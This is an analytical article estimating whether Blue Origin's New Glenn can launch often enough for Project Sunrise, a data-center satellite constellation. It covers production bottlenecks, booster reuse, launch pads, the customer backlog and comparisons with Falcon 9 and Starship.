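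Environmental approval covers the effects of a number of launches, but a company also needs a license to launch. New Glenn's license covers launches from Cape Canaveral for five years, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *FAA approves Blue Origin’s New Glenn for maiden flight*. Blue Origin received it shortly before the first flight, so it will expire around the end of 2029, when the company hopes to be launching several times a week. Flights from Vandenberg would need their own authorization.

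### A new upper stage for every launch

Every New Glenn launch uses up an upper stage. In November 2025, Limp called these stages the pacing item, meaning the part that set the launch rate. Behind the Black reported that Blue Origin could build one a month and that production was increasing.

By early December 2026, one upper stage had passed its acceptance test at Stennis, another was waiting there and 11 more were in production. Those 13 would cover a year of launches at the present FAA limit. If Blue Origin still finished one stage a month, having 11 in production would imply that each takes roughly 11 months to build. With that build time, 100 launches a year would require about 92 stages in production at once. If output has already doubled to two a month, each stage would take about five and a half months, and 100 launches a year would require about 46 in production.

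Blue Origin is spending $330 million on a Florida plant that could make up to 150 upper stages a year and should be complete by summer 2027, according to Spaceflight Now. That would be enough for nearly three launches a week, but Blue Origin will still need trained workers, suppliers and engines before it can produce that many. The plant is also meant for the 9×4, so it may not raise the launch rate much until that rocket flies.

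Engines could be the harder part. The upper stage of a 7×2 has two hydrogen-fueled BE-3U engines, and a 9×4 has four, so 100 launches a year would use 200 to 400 BE-3Us. At the upper end, Blue Origin would have to finish one every 22 hours. Building one 7×2 upper stage a month takes only 24 engines a year, while building 150 upper stages a year for the 9×4 would take 600.

Blue Origin also currently discards New Glenn's nose cone on each flight. The cone comes in two halves, so 100 launches a year would require 200 halves. In May, Limp mentioned a plan to recover and refurbish them, which would reduce the number of new ones needed.

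### Whether the upper stage could fly again

A reusable upper stage would remove most of this manufacturing problem, but Blue Origin has gone back and forth on the idea for about 15 years. In 2021 it started Project Jarvis to develop one, then shelved the project. Ars Technica's *To reuse or not reuse* (2026) reported in February that the debate had started again inside the company. A decision to build 150 stages a year suggests that Blue Origin expects them to remain expendable for some time.

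Blue Origin has a good reason to discard the upper stage, because making it reusable would leave less room for satellites. A booster returns well before reaching orbital speed, but an upper stage has to survive reentry from orbit. It would need a heat shield, landing equipment and spare fuel, and because the stage itself goes to orbit, each extra tonne would displace a tonne of satellites. If reuse added 10 tonnes, a 7×2 that could deliver 30 tonnes would deliver only 20, or 10 two-tonne satellites instead of 15. Blue Origin would then need 150 launches to deploy the satellites it could otherwise deploy in 100.

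SpaceX faced the same choice with Falcon 9. Musk gave up on reusing its upper stage and concentrated on recovering the nose cone and making the stage cheaper to build. Falcon 9's record shows that a company can launch very often while discarding upper stages, provided it can build them fast enough.

### Boosters and the time between flights

Blue Origin designed each booster for at least 25 flights. If all of them lasted that long, 100 launches a year would wear out only four boosters annually. The company would need many more than four in service, though, because each one spends time at sea, in the workshop and waiting for a payload. The number in use is

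boosters = launches a year × days between flights / 365

The only New Glenn booster to fly twice had 157 days between its flights. At that pace, 100 launches a year would take 43 boosters. It would take nine if each booster flew every 30 days, and four if each flew every two weeks. As of late 2026, Blue Origin had one flown booster in storage and two under construction. With 157 days between flights, those three boosters could support seven launches a year.

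Lost boosters matter more than worn-out ones. If a landing succeeds with probability *p* and a booster retires after 25 flights, the average number of flights it makes is

(1 − *p*²⁵) / (1 − *p*)

If 95% of landings succeeded, each booster would average about 14 flights, and Blue Origin would have to build seven new boosters a year to launch 100 times. At 99%, each would average 22 flights, and the company would need four or five new boosters a year. If landings kept succeeding only two times in three, as they have so far, each booster would average three flights, and Blue Origin would have to build 33 a year.

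Engines could wear out before the rest of the booster does. Blue Origin put a new set of BE-4s on the reused booster before its second flight, according to Behind the Black's *New Glenn launches for 3rd time, reuses first stage and lands it*. That was a sensible precaution for a first attempt at reuse, and it doesn't mean every flight will need new engines. A 7×2 fleet flying 100 times a year and landing 95% of the time would need about 49 new engines a year if they lasted as long as the boosters, and 700 if each flight used a fresh set. For the 9×4, the numbers would be 63 and 900.

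ULA would also need BE-4 engines from the same factory for its Vulcan rocket. Each Vulcan flight uses up two, so 20 flights a year would take another 40. CSIS identifies Blue Origin's ability to build enough engines for both rockets as one of the main questions about launching New Glenn at scale.

### The Northstar engine

Blue Origin plans to ease the limit on engine production with Northstar, a simplified successor to the BE-4 that it presented in November 2026. Boháč reports in *Tisíc startů ročně?*, an article for the Czech business site Euro.cz, that Northstar has half as many parts as the BE-4, is about a third lighter, and produces up to 3.18 meganewtons of thrust at liftoff. Blue Origin can 3D-print about 65% of Northstar's parts. It expects the engine to cost about 75% less to make and hopes eventually to assemble one in less than a day.

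Building one engine a day would be enough to sustain 1,000 flights a year if each nine-engine booster lasted 25 flights, since the fleet would wear out 40 boosters, or 360 engines, annually. If every flight needed new engines, the same output would support only 52 launches a year on the 7×2 or 40 on the 9×4. The number of flights Northstar can survive therefore matters more than how quickly Blue Origin can build one.

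Boháč also reports that New Glenn might one day fly more than 1,000 times a year. With expendable upper stages, that rate would require almost seven times as many stages as the new plant could build, and no factory has been announced to make the rest.

Northstar will also be the second engine upgrade in a short time. Blue Origin had already planned to raise the combined thrust of the 7×2's seven BE-4s from 17.2 to 19.9 meganewtons (*Upgraded Engines and Subcooled Components Drive Enhanced Performance*). Each upgrade could help the rocket carry more, but flights with an old engine provide only limited evidence about a new engine's reliability. Blue Origin would introduce Northstar just as it tried to launch much more often.

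### Ships and payload buildings

New Glenn's one landing ship, *Jacklyn*, waited about 600 km offshore for the second flight. If the ship averages 10 km per hour, the trip takes two and a half days each way. If waiting, securing the booster and unloading it in port take five more days, a full cycle takes 10 days. One ship could then support about 36 launches a year, and 100 launches a year would require three ships.

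Blue Origin plans to add two landing ships, for a total of three. On a 10-day cycle, they could handle about 110 landings a year, with almost no allowance for storms or repairs. On a 14-day cycle, the company would need four ships. The new Amazon contract also calls for more transport and landing vessels, but it isn't clear whether these are the two ships already planned.

Project Sunrise would complicate the arrangement. On a south-southeasterly path from Florida, a point 600 km away is between the Bahamas and Cuba, where a ship would have less room than in the open Atlantic. Launching from California would avoid that problem, but a ship in the Pacific could not easily be used for Florida launches. Even so, a landing ship is easier to add than a launch pad, and with one ship Blue Origin could fly three times as often as the FAA now allows.

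Preparing the satellites for launch could become a limit sooner. Blue Origin has begun building a payload center at Cape Canaveral for up to 16 commercial and national security missions a year, according to WFTV's *Blue Origin breaks ground on new payload processing facility at Cape Canaveral* (2026). It will have four large processing bays and two bays for sealing payloads inside the nose cone. At that rate, 100 launches a year would need more than six such centers.

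Crews could work much faster in a building devoted to one constellation because they can repeat the same steps for every batch of identical satellites, while each national security satellite may need special equipment and handling. Amazon prepares its internet satellites at its own center nearby, so they don't all have to pass through Blue Origin's. Project Sunrise would probably need a similar center, and a second one if it launched from both coasts.

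### When the larger rocket could help

The 9×4 would reduce the number of launches Project Sunrise needs, but Blue Origin has not given a firm date for its first flight. When the company unveiled it in November 2025, press reports suggested it could enter service as early as 2027. LC-36B was still under construction in October 2026, and the new upper-stage plant is not due until summer 2027, so a first flight that year would leave little time to build and test the rocket.

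Amazon's order is a better guide to when the 9×4 will fly. It includes 70 launches on the 9×4 under a contract with flights beginning in 2029, and GeekRadar describes Amazon as the rocket's first announced customer. Blue Origin could fly test missions or other payloads earlier. The order also doesn't specify which version of New Glenn will fly first, so 2029 isn't a firm date for the 9×4.

A delay to the 9×4 would affect how often New Glenn can launch as well as the size of each batch. The 9×4 is the reason for the second pad and the 150-stage factory, so Blue Origin's plan for frequent launches depends heavily on a rocket that has not flown. Until it does, the 7×2 will have to carry almost all the satellites, launching from LC-36A.

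### The tightest limit

Launch pads look like the tightest limit. In April, Limp told Bloomberg Television that Blue Origin had "plenty of hardware" for 8 to 12 flights in 2026, as quoted by Fortune. A month later the company lost its only pad, and it hasn't flown since. It has kept building upper stages, so for now it has more than it can launch.

After launch pads, upper stages are the most likely main limit on New Glenn's launch rate. They were the main limit a year ago, and supporting 100 launches a year would require building them about eight times as fast as in late 2025. But Blue Origin is building a factory for them, with a completion date and more planned capacity than that rate requires. It has no comparable date for a second working pad, and it has never launched New Glenn from LC-36A twice in less than five months.

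The shortage of pads is worse for Project Sunrise because the only site that suits its orbits is undeveloped, and launching from Florida would cut each batch from 15 satellites to 11 or 12. If LC-36A reached the proposed limit of 50 launches a year and were used for nothing else, it could deploy at most 600 two-tonne satellites annually, about 14% of the pace needed for the first half of the constellation.

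The first two flights of 2027 will give some early evidence of how quickly Blue Origin can reuse the rebuilt pad. They are provisionally scheduled 29 days apart, about four times the average gap allowed at each pad if two pads shared 100 launches a year. If Blue Origin can cut the gap to a week or two, the supply of upper stages and BE-3U engines will probably become the tighter limit again.

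## Launches already promised to other customers

New Glenn has flown three times, and Blue Origin has sold at least 147 launches on it, all but three of them for Amazon. Blue Origin has also promised launches to NASA, the US military and AST SpaceMobile, and it will probably need 100 to 200 more for TeraWave, its own communications network. Project Sunrise can use only the launches left after all of these.

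### Amazon's 120 launches

On December 3, 2026, Amazon announced an order for 120 New Glenn launches, 50 on the 7×2 and 70 on the larger 9×4. The launches will begin in 2029 and carry more than 5,000 satellites, an average of about 42 per launch. Some of the satellites are for the second generation of Amazon's Leo internet constellation, and others will connect directly to phones. Amazon had already booked 24 launches for the first generation, which brings its total to 144.

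Amazon has gradually come to rely on New Glenn. In 2022 it ordered 12 launches over five years, with options for 15 more, according to Blue Origin. By early 2026 it had 24 firm New Glenn launches out of 102 booked on all rockets, according to Behind the Black's *Amazon buys ten more launches from SpaceX*. The new order raises New Glenn's share from about a quarter to about two-thirds.

Amazon's order for 120 launches would take up more of New Glenn's yearly capacity if it were spread over fewer years. *Amazon Buys 120 Blue Origin Rocket Launches* (Faisal, 2026) describes the order as capacity "through the 2030s." Amazon would need 24 launches a year to use all 120 in five years, or 12 a year to use them in ten.

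Amazon is unlikely to give up any of its places in the queue, because it has satellites waiting for rockets. It had built more than 1,000 by October but had a little over 400 in orbit in December. A failed launch of ULA's Vulcan rocket destroyed another 40 on November 15. That leaves more than 500 on the ground, enough for 11 New Glenn launches of 48 satellites each. *Amazon Locks in 120 More Launches with Blue Origin* (Neenan, 2026) attributes the constellation's delays to difficulty finding launches.

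Amazon will need more launches after this contract because it plans to expand Leo to more than 7,000 satellites. If each lasted five years, Amazon would have to replace 1,400 a year, which would take about 33 launches annually at 42 satellites per launch. It could use other rockets for some of those launches.

### The rest of the queue

Blue Origin received two smaller orders in November 2026. In one, Google booked a single New Glenn launch for the first quarter of 2029 to carry satellites for Suncatcher, its orbital computing project, to a sun-synchronous orbit. EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026) reports that each satellite could have about as much computing capacity as one data-center rack, but that Blue Origin did not disclose how many would fly or what Google would pay. Google and its partner Planet had launched a first prototype on a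 SpaceX rocket in October.

EnduroSat, a Bulgarian satellite maker, has reserved two launches from Cape Canaveral starting in 2029. It will resell the capacity to customers whose satellites it builds, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Launch Is the Constraint* (2026).

In November 2024, AST SpaceMobile signed an agreement with Blue Origin for multiple launches. Behind the Black's *AST Spacemobile signs multi-launch agreement with Blue Origin* describes a plan to launch about 60 BlueBird satellites in 2025 and 2026. New Glenn has launched one so far, but left it in an orbit too low for the satellite to be saved.

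AST SpaceMobile expected to fit up to eight BlueBirds on each New Glenn, according to Via Satellite (2024). But BlueBird 7 weighed 6.1 tonnes, and eight like it would weigh about 49 tonnes, more than the 45 tonnes Blue Origin quotes for the 7×2. Six would weigh about 37 tonnes, which a mature 7×2 might be able to carry. At six per launch, 60 satellites would take 10 launches, though AST SpaceMobile can move some of them to other rockets.

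Launches for NASA's lunar program are harder to count. According to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Seeks FCC Authority for Orbital Data Center* (2026), Blue Origin is to supply a test lander for Artemis III, a 2027 mission in low Earth orbit, and the crewed lander for Artemis V, a later mission to the Moon's surface. The crewed lander, in the design NASA chose in 2023, refuels in space, so one Moon landing could require several New Glenn launches.

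Blue Origin seems to treat landing people on the Moon as a priority. In January 2026 it paused flights of New Shepard, its small rocket for tourists and experiments, for at least two years to put more resources into that work.

In April 2025 Blue Origin also became one of the companies contracted to launch the most critical US military and intelligence satellites (ASDNews, *New Glenn Awarded Critical National Security Space Launch Contract*, 2025). At the time, the Space Force expected to give it about seven missions.

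Other agreements don't add a definite number of launches. In September 2026, NASA added the 9×4 to one of its main launch contracts (Dooren, 2026, *NASA Adds Blue Origin New Glenn 9x4 to Launch Services Contract*). This makes the rocket eligible for NASA missions but isn't an order for a launch. In 2022, Blue Origin also listed the satellite operators Eutelsat, JSAT and Telesat as customers.

| Customer | Date of agreement | Launches | Planned dates |
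|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first generation | 2022, later expanded | 24 | First one planned for June 2026 |
| Amazon, later generations | December 2026 | 120 | From 2029 |
| EnduroSat | November 2026 | 2 | From 2029 |
| Google | November 2026 | 1 | Early 2029 |
| AST SpaceMobile | November 2024 | 10 (assumption) | Originally 2025–2026 |
| NASA lunar landers | Several | 10 (assumption) | From 2027 |
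| US national security | April 2025 | About 7 | Assigned year by year |

These add up to 174 launches, and Amazon accounts for 83% of them.

### TeraWave comes first

TeraWave is Blue Origin's largest planned use of its own rocket apart from Project Sunrise. The company announced the satellite network in January 2026 to serve businesses, data centers and governments. It would have 5,280 satellites in low Earth orbit and 128 in medium Earth orbit. The news aggregator Particle News gives altitudes of about 520 to 540 km for the lower satellites and roughly 8,000 to 24,200 km for the higher ones.

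Project Sunrise needs TeraWave or a similar network to carry its data to the ground. Until one is working, Project Sunrise satellites could run AI models but would have no practical way to send back much of the output.

Blue Origin might not need all of TeraWave to start Project Sunrise. Blue Origin says TeraWave's 128 higher satellites would carry up to 6 terabits per second over laser links, while the lower ones would serve customers by radio at up to 144 gigabits per second. A few dozen of the higher satellites might be enough for an early version of the data center. But the finished constellation would need much more network capacity, and Blue Origin would be selling some of TeraWave's capacity to other customers.

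Blue Origin plans to begin deployment in the last quarter of 2027. That was still the target in October 2026, but New Glenn's return to flight has slipped since then. Payload, a space-industry publication, expects New Glenn to launch much of the network. Blue Origin would have trouble finding enough capacity elsewhere. Nexithon Technologies reports that SpaceX has told several operators that Falcon 9's schedule is full into 2028 or 2029.

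Without a published satellite mass, the number of launches has to be estimated from how many satellites each one might carry. Amazon's planned load of 48 satellites is a reasonable middle case for the lower orbits. For the higher orbits, a rough guide is the 7×2's capacity of 13 tonnes to geostationary transfer orbit, which would allow four to six satellites per launch if each weighed two to three tonnes.

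| Case | Lower satellites per launch | Higher satellites per launch | Launches for TeraWave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large batches, mostly on the 9×4 | 70 | 6 | 98 |
| Middle case | 48 | 5 | 136 |
| Heavier satellites | 30 | 4 | 208 |

In the middle case, building TeraWave in five years would take about 27 launches a year. If the lower satellites also lasted five years, replacing them would then take 22 launches a year, so finishing TeraWave would free up only about five a year for Project Sunrise.

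### The satellite factory in Texas

Blue Origin is also preparing to build satellites in large numbers, and in October 2026 it committed $550 million to a manufacturing complex in Texas (SatNews, *Blue Origin Commits $550M to Texas Satellite Complex*, 2026). *Amazon Hits 1,000 Sat Milestone; Blue Origin Bolsters Sat Manufacturing* (Jewett, 2026) also covers the expansion and reports that Amazon has built its thousandth satellite.

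The investment is a sign that Blue Origin is serious about building constellations, but its size does not show how many satellites the complex could make. Building TeraWave in five years would take about three satellites a day, or 1,080 a year, which is roughly as many as Amazon had made in total by October 2026.

Project Sunrise would need about 12 satellites a day to deploy the first half of its constellation at 4,300 a year, and 28 a day to replace the full constellation every five years. Its satellites would also need much larger solar panels and radiators than Amazon's, so a factory designed for TeraWave might not suit them.

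Building satellites quickly would not help much without enough rockets to launch them. Amazon has built satellites faster than it can launch them, and about 500 are waiting. A similar backlog would be worse for data-center satellites because their chips would become outdated in storage.

### What remains for Project Sunrise

If Blue Origin launched 24 of the 174 outside missions by the end of 2028, with eight in 2027 and 16 in 2028, 150 would remain for 2029 or later. That pace would be a big improvement on its record, and the FAA would have to raise its present limit of 12 launches a year. Completing the remaining missions would take 30 launches a year over five years, or 15 a year over ten.

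The table subtracts those launches from three possible launch rates, then subtracts another 27 a year for TeraWave. A negative number means Blue Origin has promised or planned more launches than it could carry out.

| Total launches a year | Left after outside customers, five-year spread | Left after TeraWave too | Left after outside customers, ten-year spread | Left after TeraWave too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
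| 25 | −5 | −32 | 10 | −17 |
| 50 | 20 | −7 | 35 | 8 |
| 100 | 70 | 43 | 85 | 58 |

At 25 launches a year, Blue Origin would have none left for Project Sunrise on either schedule. At 50 a year, the limit it has requested for its existing pad, it would have at most eight left. Eight launches could carry 384 satellites a year at 48 per launch, or 120 at 15 per launch.

At 100 launches a year, 43 to 58 would be available for Project Sunrise. With 48 satellites per launch, those could deploy about 2,060 to 2,780 satellites a year, around half to two-thirds of the 4,300 a year needed for the first half of the constellation. With 15 per launch, they could deploy 645 to 870 a year.

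To launch 4,300 Project Sunrise satellites a year and keep its other commitments, Blue Origin would need 132 to 147 launches a year with batches of 48, or 329 to 344 with batches of 15. The backlog adds substantially to the total if the satellites are light, but with two-tonne satellites, Project Sunrise itself accounts for most of the launches.

These estimates leave out new customers, and Blue Origin signed three launch contracts from November 19 to December 3. They also assume that no order shrinks. Amazon could fall behind on its second generation, for example, or AST SpaceMobile could launch its satellites on other rockets.

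Launches are also not fully interchangeable. An available launch from Florida is less useful to Project Sunrise because the rocket can carry less payload when it has to turn toward a near-polar orbit. If Blue Origin opened its planned pad in California, Project Sunrise would not have to compete with Amazon for a place to launch, but it would still compete for upper stages and engines.

### How the backlog could help

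The orders that fill New Glenn's schedule could also help Blue Origin build a larger launch program. Factories and trained crews cost money whether or not a rocket flies, so investing in them is safer when Blue Origin knows that customers will use them. Sacra's *Kuiper Anchors New Glenn Launches* makes this argument about Amazon's earlier and much smaller order, saying that an expensive rocket is easier to finance when the costs of engine production, pad crews and mission planning are spread across dozens of booked flights.

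The new contract also includes a launch pad at Cape Canaveral for the 9×4, more New Glenn production, and additional transport and landing vessels, according to Faisal, who cites a Reuters report that the deal is probably worth billions of dollars. Pads and upper stages are the two tightest limits on New Glenn's launch rate, so Amazon's order supports investment in what Project Sunrise needs most.

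NASA's lunar program helps in a similar way. In July 2026 NASA agreed to let Blue Origin test New Glenn upper stages on a stand at Stennis Space Center, citing Artemis missions from 2027 onward. Blue Origin can apply what it learns there to every launch, not just lunar ones.

The backlog also gives Blue Origin flight experience that ground tests can't provide. Because one of its first three flights failed, New Glenn would need another 90 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that it succeeds more than 95% of the time. Amazon has ordered more than enough launches for that, and most will release dozens of satellites at once. Blue Origin could find the rocket's remaining faults before launching its own constellation, although this would put its customers' satellites at risk.

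But Project Sunrise may not be able to use all the new equipment. Amazon describes the infrastructure in its contract as dedicated to Leo, which suggests that Amazon will have priority on at least some of it. Amazon will also need both Florida pads, because it has booked both versions of the rocket and, according to Blue Origin's *Returning Launch Complex 36 to Two Pads*, the 7×2 will continue to launch from LC-36A.

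Blue Origin also has a commercial incentive to put outside customers first. If it delays a paid launch, it may lose revenue or the customer, whereas it can postpone its own data center without breaking a contract. Aviation Week's *Amazon Commits To 120 Additional New Glenn Launches* (2026) describes an industry struggling with rocket supply, so Blue Origin could probably sell any launch it keeps for itself.

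The FCC's deadlines largely determine whether the backlog helps Blue Origin more than it hurts. If the FCC granted a license in 2027 with the six-year milestone, Blue Origin would need 25,800 satellites in orbit by 2033. A five-year schedule for Amazon's new order would also end in 2033, so Blue Origin would have to launch for both programs at the same time, before it had gained much from the practice.

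Under the 14-year schedule, a license granted in 2027 would require only one working satellite by 2034 and 5,160 by 2036. At 48 satellites per launch, deploying 5,160 would take 108 launches. If Blue Origin were launching 100 times a year, the 43 to 58 launches left for Project Sunrise each year could deploy them in two to two and a half years. At 15 satellites per launch, deployment would take 344 launches, or about six to eight years, so Blue Origin would have to reach 100 launches a year by around 2030 at the latest.

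## How fast other launch programs have grown

SpaceX's Falcon 9 is the only rocket that has flown more than 100 times in a year. It reached that rate 14 years after its first flight. Blue Origin wants New Glenn to launch several times a week by the end of the decade, about five years after the rocket's first flight.

### Falcon 9 year by year

| Year | Falcon 9 launches | Starlink satellites launched (approximate) |
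|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2 | 0 |
| 2011 | 0 | 0 |
| 2012 | 2 | 0 |
| 2013 | 3 | 0 |
| 2014 | 6 | 0 |
| 2015 | 7 | 0 |
| 2016 | 8 | 0 |
| 2017 | 18 | 0 |
| 2018 | 20 | 0 |
| 2019 | 11 | 100 |
| 2020 | 26 | 800 |
| 2021 | 31 | 1,000 |
| 2022 | 60 | 1,700 |
| 2023 | 91 | 2,000 |
| 2024 | 132 | 2,000 |
| 2025 | 165 | 3,200 |
| 2026, to December 5 | 127 | 2,300 |

Falcon 9 flew at most eight times in each of its first seven calendar years. It passed 10 launches a year in 2017, 25 in 2020, 50 in 2022 and 100 in 2024. From 2020 to 2025, its launch rate grew by an average of 45% a year.

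Falcon 9's launch rate has fallen in 2026 as SpaceX begins to move Starlink to Starship, its much larger rocket. Falcon 9 made its last Starlink launch from Florida in August and flew only seven times in November, about half its monthly average in 2025.

SpaceX has also missed its launch targets, though by much less than Blue Origin. In December 2024 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, expected 175 to 180 launches in 2025, and the company made 165.

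### What made the growth possible

Having several pads helped SpaceX recover from its own explosion. In September 2016, a Falcon 9 blew up during fueling and put the company's main Florida pad out of use for more than a year. SpaceX resumed launches 135 days later from its California pad, then used a second Florida pad it was already preparing. It launched 18 times in 2017, more than twice as often as in any earlier year. Blue Origin had no second pad, and its return to flight will take at least 239 days.

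In 2025 SpaceX launched a Falcon 9 from each of three pads every 6.6 days on average. That is slightly more often than Blue Origin would need to launch from each of two pads, every 7.3 days, to reach 100 New Glenn launches a year. SpaceX is still getting faster, and in November 2026 it launched twice from its California pad within 33 hours.

SpaceX reused its boosters, so it did not have to build one for every launch. One Falcon 9 booster flew eight times between March 17 and December 5, 2026, an average of 38 days apart, and another has flown 37 times in all. SpaceX also reuses the halves of the nose cone, some of which have flown 40 times.

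SpaceX still had to build 165 upper stages in 2025, or one every 53 hours. That rate is easier to reach with Falcon 9 than it would be with New Glenn. A Falcon 9 upper stage has one engine, a version of the booster's engine, and burns the same kerosene and oxygen. New Glenn's upper-stage engines share little with its booster engines.

Starlink gave SpaceX a reason to launch often. Falcon 9 launches fell from 20 in 2018 to 11 in 2019, when few customers had satellites ready. In 2020, Starlink accounted for 14 of the 26 launches. By 2025 it accounted for 122 of 165, according to Stacker, leaving 43 for everyone else. Project Sunrise and TeraWave could give Blue Origin a similar reason to launch New Glenn often.

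Falcon 9's reliability also limited interruptions to its launch schedule. The current version has failed once in more than 650 flights, in July 2024, and SpaceX resumed launches about two weeks later.

### Starlink's deployment and the world's launches

Project Sunrise would need 8,600 satellites a year in the last three years before a nine-year deadline. In 2025, Starlink's best year so far, SpaceX launched about 37% of that number. It had launched 11,979 Starlink satellites by May 2026, according to KeepTrack (2026), and the total is now about 13,000. Blue Origin would have to launch about twice as many satellites in three years as SpaceX has in seven and a half.

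Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) reports that more than 11,000 SpaceX satellites are in orbit. Project Sunrise's first milestone of 25,800 working satellites is more than twice that number.

The world made roughly 320 orbital launch attempts in 2025. Falcon 9 made about half of them and flew nearly twice as often as all of China's rockets combined, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9 rockets into orbit in 2025* (2026). Project Sunrise would need 573 launches a year with batches of 15 satellites, which is 1.8 times the 2025 world total. With batches of 48, it would need 179 a year, slightly more than Falcon 9's record.

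Total mass is a better measure because it doesn't depend on the size of the rocket. SpaceX launched 2,213 tonnes to orbit in 2025, up from 1,210 in 2023, according to its IPO prospectus. Fortune (2026), citing the prospectus, reports that SpaceX has launched more than 80% of the world's total each year since 2023. The world total for 2025 was therefore less than about 2,800 tonnes. If each Project Sunrise satellite weighed two tonnes, 8,600 of them would weigh 17,200 tonnes, more than six times that total. At half a tonne each, they would weigh 4,300 tonnes, which is still more than the world launched in 2025.

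### New Glenn on Falcon 9's curve

In their first two calendar years, New Glenn flew three times and Falcon 9 flew twice. The table below shows when New Glenn would reach the launch rates Project Sunrise needs if it followed Falcon 9's growth from three different starting points.

| Launches a year | What they would support | Curve starts with New Glenn's 2025 debut | Curve starts again in 2027 | 2027 matches Falcon 9's 2017 |
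|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | First half of the constellation, batches of 100 | 2037 | 2039 | 2032 |
| 86 | Second half, batches of 100 | 2038 | 2040 | 2033 |
| 90 | First half, batches of 48 | 2038 | 2040 | 2033 |
| 103 | Replacements, batches of 100 | 2039 | 2041 | 2034 |
| 179 | Second half, batches of 48 | Never reached by Falcon 9 | Never reached by Falcon 9 | Never reached by Falcon 9 |
| 287 | First half, batches of 15 | Never reached by Falcon 9 | Never reached by Falcon 9 | Never reached by Falcon 9 |

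The last column is the most favorable to Blue Origin. In 2017 SpaceX was recovering from a pad explosion and had just begun to reuse boosters, much like Blue Origin now. But Falcon 9 had already flown 28 times by then, so Blue Origin would be starting with far less experience.

Even this version would narrowly miss the six-year milestone for a license granted in 2027. New Glenn would fly 257 times from 2027 through 2033, enough for 25,700 satellites at 100 per launch if Blue Origin used every flight for Project Sunrise. If the 174 launches for outside customers came first, the remaining 83 could carry 8,300 satellites at 100 per launch, about 4,000 at 48 per launch or 1,245 at 15 per launch.

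If Blue Origin followed the growth curve starting from New Glenn's debut, it would make only 64 launches from 2027 through 2033 and would not finish the 174 outside launches until 2037.

### Reasons New Glenn could grow faster or slower

Blue Origin can skip some of SpaceX's early work. SpaceX first reused a Falcon 9 booster almost seven years after the rocket's first flight, while Blue Origin took 15 months to do the same with New Glenn. Engineers now know that frequent reuse works, and Blue Origin can hire people who have done it. The company has also raised more than $10 billion. It has far more launches booked than SpaceX did in Falcon 9's early years, so it is unlikely to run short of customers as SpaceX did in 2019.

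A larger rocket also needs fewer flights to launch the same mass. At 30 tonnes per launch, New Glenn could match the mass SpaceX launched in 2025 with about 74 flights. But the batch sizes in the table already include that advantage, so it is not a reason to expect the launch rate to grow faster.

The upper stage is the main reason to expect slower growth. It burns liquid hydrogen, which has to be kept at about −253 degrees Celsius, leaks easily and takes up a lot of room, so the stage needs large, well-insulated tanks. The stage is also expensive to throw away. SpaceX can truck Falcon 9 stages between California, Texas and Florida because they are only 3.7 m wide, while New Glenn's stages have to travel long distances by ship.

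Blue Origin's goal would require New Glenn launches to increase faster than Falcon 9 launches ever did from a similar base. Going from the eight launches scheduled for 2027 to two a week in 2030 would be a 13-fold increase in three years. Falcon 9's largest three-year increase after 2012 was about 5.5-fold, from 11 launches in 2019 to 60 in 2022.

The number of satellites expected per launch has also fallen. In 2022 Amazon's suppliers expected New Glenn to carry 61 of its internet satellites, Vulcan 45 and Ariane 6 between 35 and 40, according to The Space Review's *A megaconstellation megadeal*. The current figures for early flights are 48, 40 and 32 respectively.

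### Buying launches on Starship

If New Glenn's launch rate can't grow fast enough, Blue Origin could try to buy launches from other companies. Starship is the only other rocket that might carry a large part of Project Sunrise. SpaceX is designing both of Starship's stages to be reusable, so it wouldn't have to build a new upper stage for every launch.

Starship first reached orbit on September 28, 2026, on its 14th flight (Wall, 2026, *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*). It released 26 of SpaceX's new Starlink V3 satellites (CircleID, *SpaceX Deploys First 26 Starlink V3 Satellites on Starship*).

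SpaceX hoped to recover both stages on the next flight, on November 13. It had caught boosters with the launch tower's arms on three earlier flights, but this time it sent the booster into the sea for safety reasons, according to *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake* (Boyle, 2026). The tower caught an upper stage for the first time, after a 22.5-hour flight, according to *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (Aviation Week, 2026). SpaceX has therefore never caught both stages on the same flight.

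Starship's next launch, no earlier than December 16, is due to carry another 26 satellites (林, 2026, *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場*). The 33-day gap between launches would be its shortest yet (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*). At that spacing, Starship would fly 11 times a year.

SpaceX has asked the FAA to raise the annual limit at its Texas site from 25 Starship launches to 456 (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX wants to launch Starship more than 450 times per year*). Musk has predicted daily flights in 2027 (Aviation Week, 2026, *Elon Musk Sees SpaceX Achieving Daily Starship Flights In 2027*). Going from 11 flights a year to 365 within a year would be a far faster increase than any in Falcon 9's history.

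Starship is designed to carry 100 tonnes to orbit, according to *The SpaceX IPO filing is filled with AI bets, Starship dreams* (2026). If the dispenser and a high near-polar orbit reduced that to 80 tonnes, which is a guess, each flight could carry 40 two-tonne satellites. The full constellation would take 1,290 launches, including 215 a year in the last three years of deployment. That annual rate is less than half what SpaceX has requested, but about 20 times Starship's current pace.

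Starship would probably need changes to carry another company's data-center satellites, since SpaceX designed its current release system for flat Starlink satellites. Launching from Texas is also a problem because the direct path to Project Sunrise's orbits crosses Mexico. SpaceX is preparing to launch Starship from Florida too, but from there it would have to turn in flight to reach them, as New Glenn would.

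SpaceX launches satellites for its competitors, and its December schedule includes flights for OneWeb and Amazon. But it will also want Starship for its own data centers, which it plans to start deploying as early as 2028, according to Fortune. To keep its full Starmind license, it would need 100,000 satellites in orbit by 2035, which would take 2,500 flights at 40 satellites per launch. SpaceX would have little reason to give a direct rival a large share of its launches until it had more than it needed.

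### What Falcon 9, Vulcan and Ariane 6 could spare

Moving Starlink to Starship could free more than 100 Falcon 9 launches a year. But SpaceX may not keep all of that capacity. It has already reassigned one of Falcon 9's landing ships to Starship. Operators have heard that Falcon 9 is booked into 2028 or 2029, and government missions take up much of its schedule. All seven Falcon 9 launches in November 2026 were for the US military, intelligence agencies or NASA.

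Falcon 9 is also small for this job. It carries about 14 tonnes of Starlink satellites to a low near-polar orbit, the mass of seven two-tonne satellites. Even 100 launches would deploy 700 Project Sunrise satellites a year, or 8% of the 8,600 needed.

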